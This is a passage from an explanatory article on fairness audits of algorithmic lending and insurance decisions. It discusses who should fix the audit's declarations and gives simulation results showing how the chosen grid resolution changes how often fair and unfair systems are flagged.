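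The agency agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, the commissioner since early 2026, though the prediction concerns the agency's work in general.

### Who should make the two declarations?

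One objection to the six steps is that whoever defines fairness also determines the audit's result. The simulations support this objection. The regulator sets the scale of legitimate clusters by laying a grid of points over the city, and a finer grid allows more local variation. In these simulations, the auditor knew the cities' true maps.

| Grid | Distance between points | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
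|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | Whole width of the city | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 × 3 | Half | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 × 4 | A third | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 × 5 | A quarter | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 × 6 | A fifth | 0.6% | 11.0% |

A company that switched from a 3 × 3 to a 5 × 5 grid would cut its risk of detection by two thirds, and it could defend the finer grid as more realistic. More data can't show which grid is right, because a harmless cluster and an unjust one can look identical on a map.

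Jafta and colleagues answer that the regulator should fix both declarations, and record them with a date, before anyone examines the outcomes. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. The auditor would also report the verdict for the next coarser and finer grids, so that readers can see whether it depends on the choice of grid. Jafta and colleagues note that City B's flag might disappear under a finer grid.

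This works well for an outside regulator but poorly for a company that audits itself. The company already holds its decisions, so it can try every grid in private and then register the one that clears it. An auditor paid by the company has a similar incentive. The declarations should therefore come from someone who has no access to the outcomes and no stake in them. Despite its faults, Colorado's draft had this advantage over New York's letter. Companies will then lobby over the declarations, as the insurers' counterproposal shows, but they will have to do so in public.

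Every auditor makes these choices anyway. An auditor who controls only for age and income treats all regional variation as illegitimate, usually without saying so. The harder problem is that regulators may not have the staff to choose well. New York City's agency struggled to check compliance with a much simpler rule, citing a lack of resources.

The method may also fail in some cities, whatever the regulator declares. In the two-district town, even the coarsest grid allows refusals to rise steadily from north to south, as group B's share does. The fair system would reproduce most of the disparity, and the lender would probably pass. A regulator could then allow no regional variation and accept more false alarms, or replace the grid with measured causes. If flood risk is the legitimate reason for higher prices in South, the regulator can add each home's height above the river to the list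 of relevant facts, and the insurer then doesn't need a general allowance for the district.
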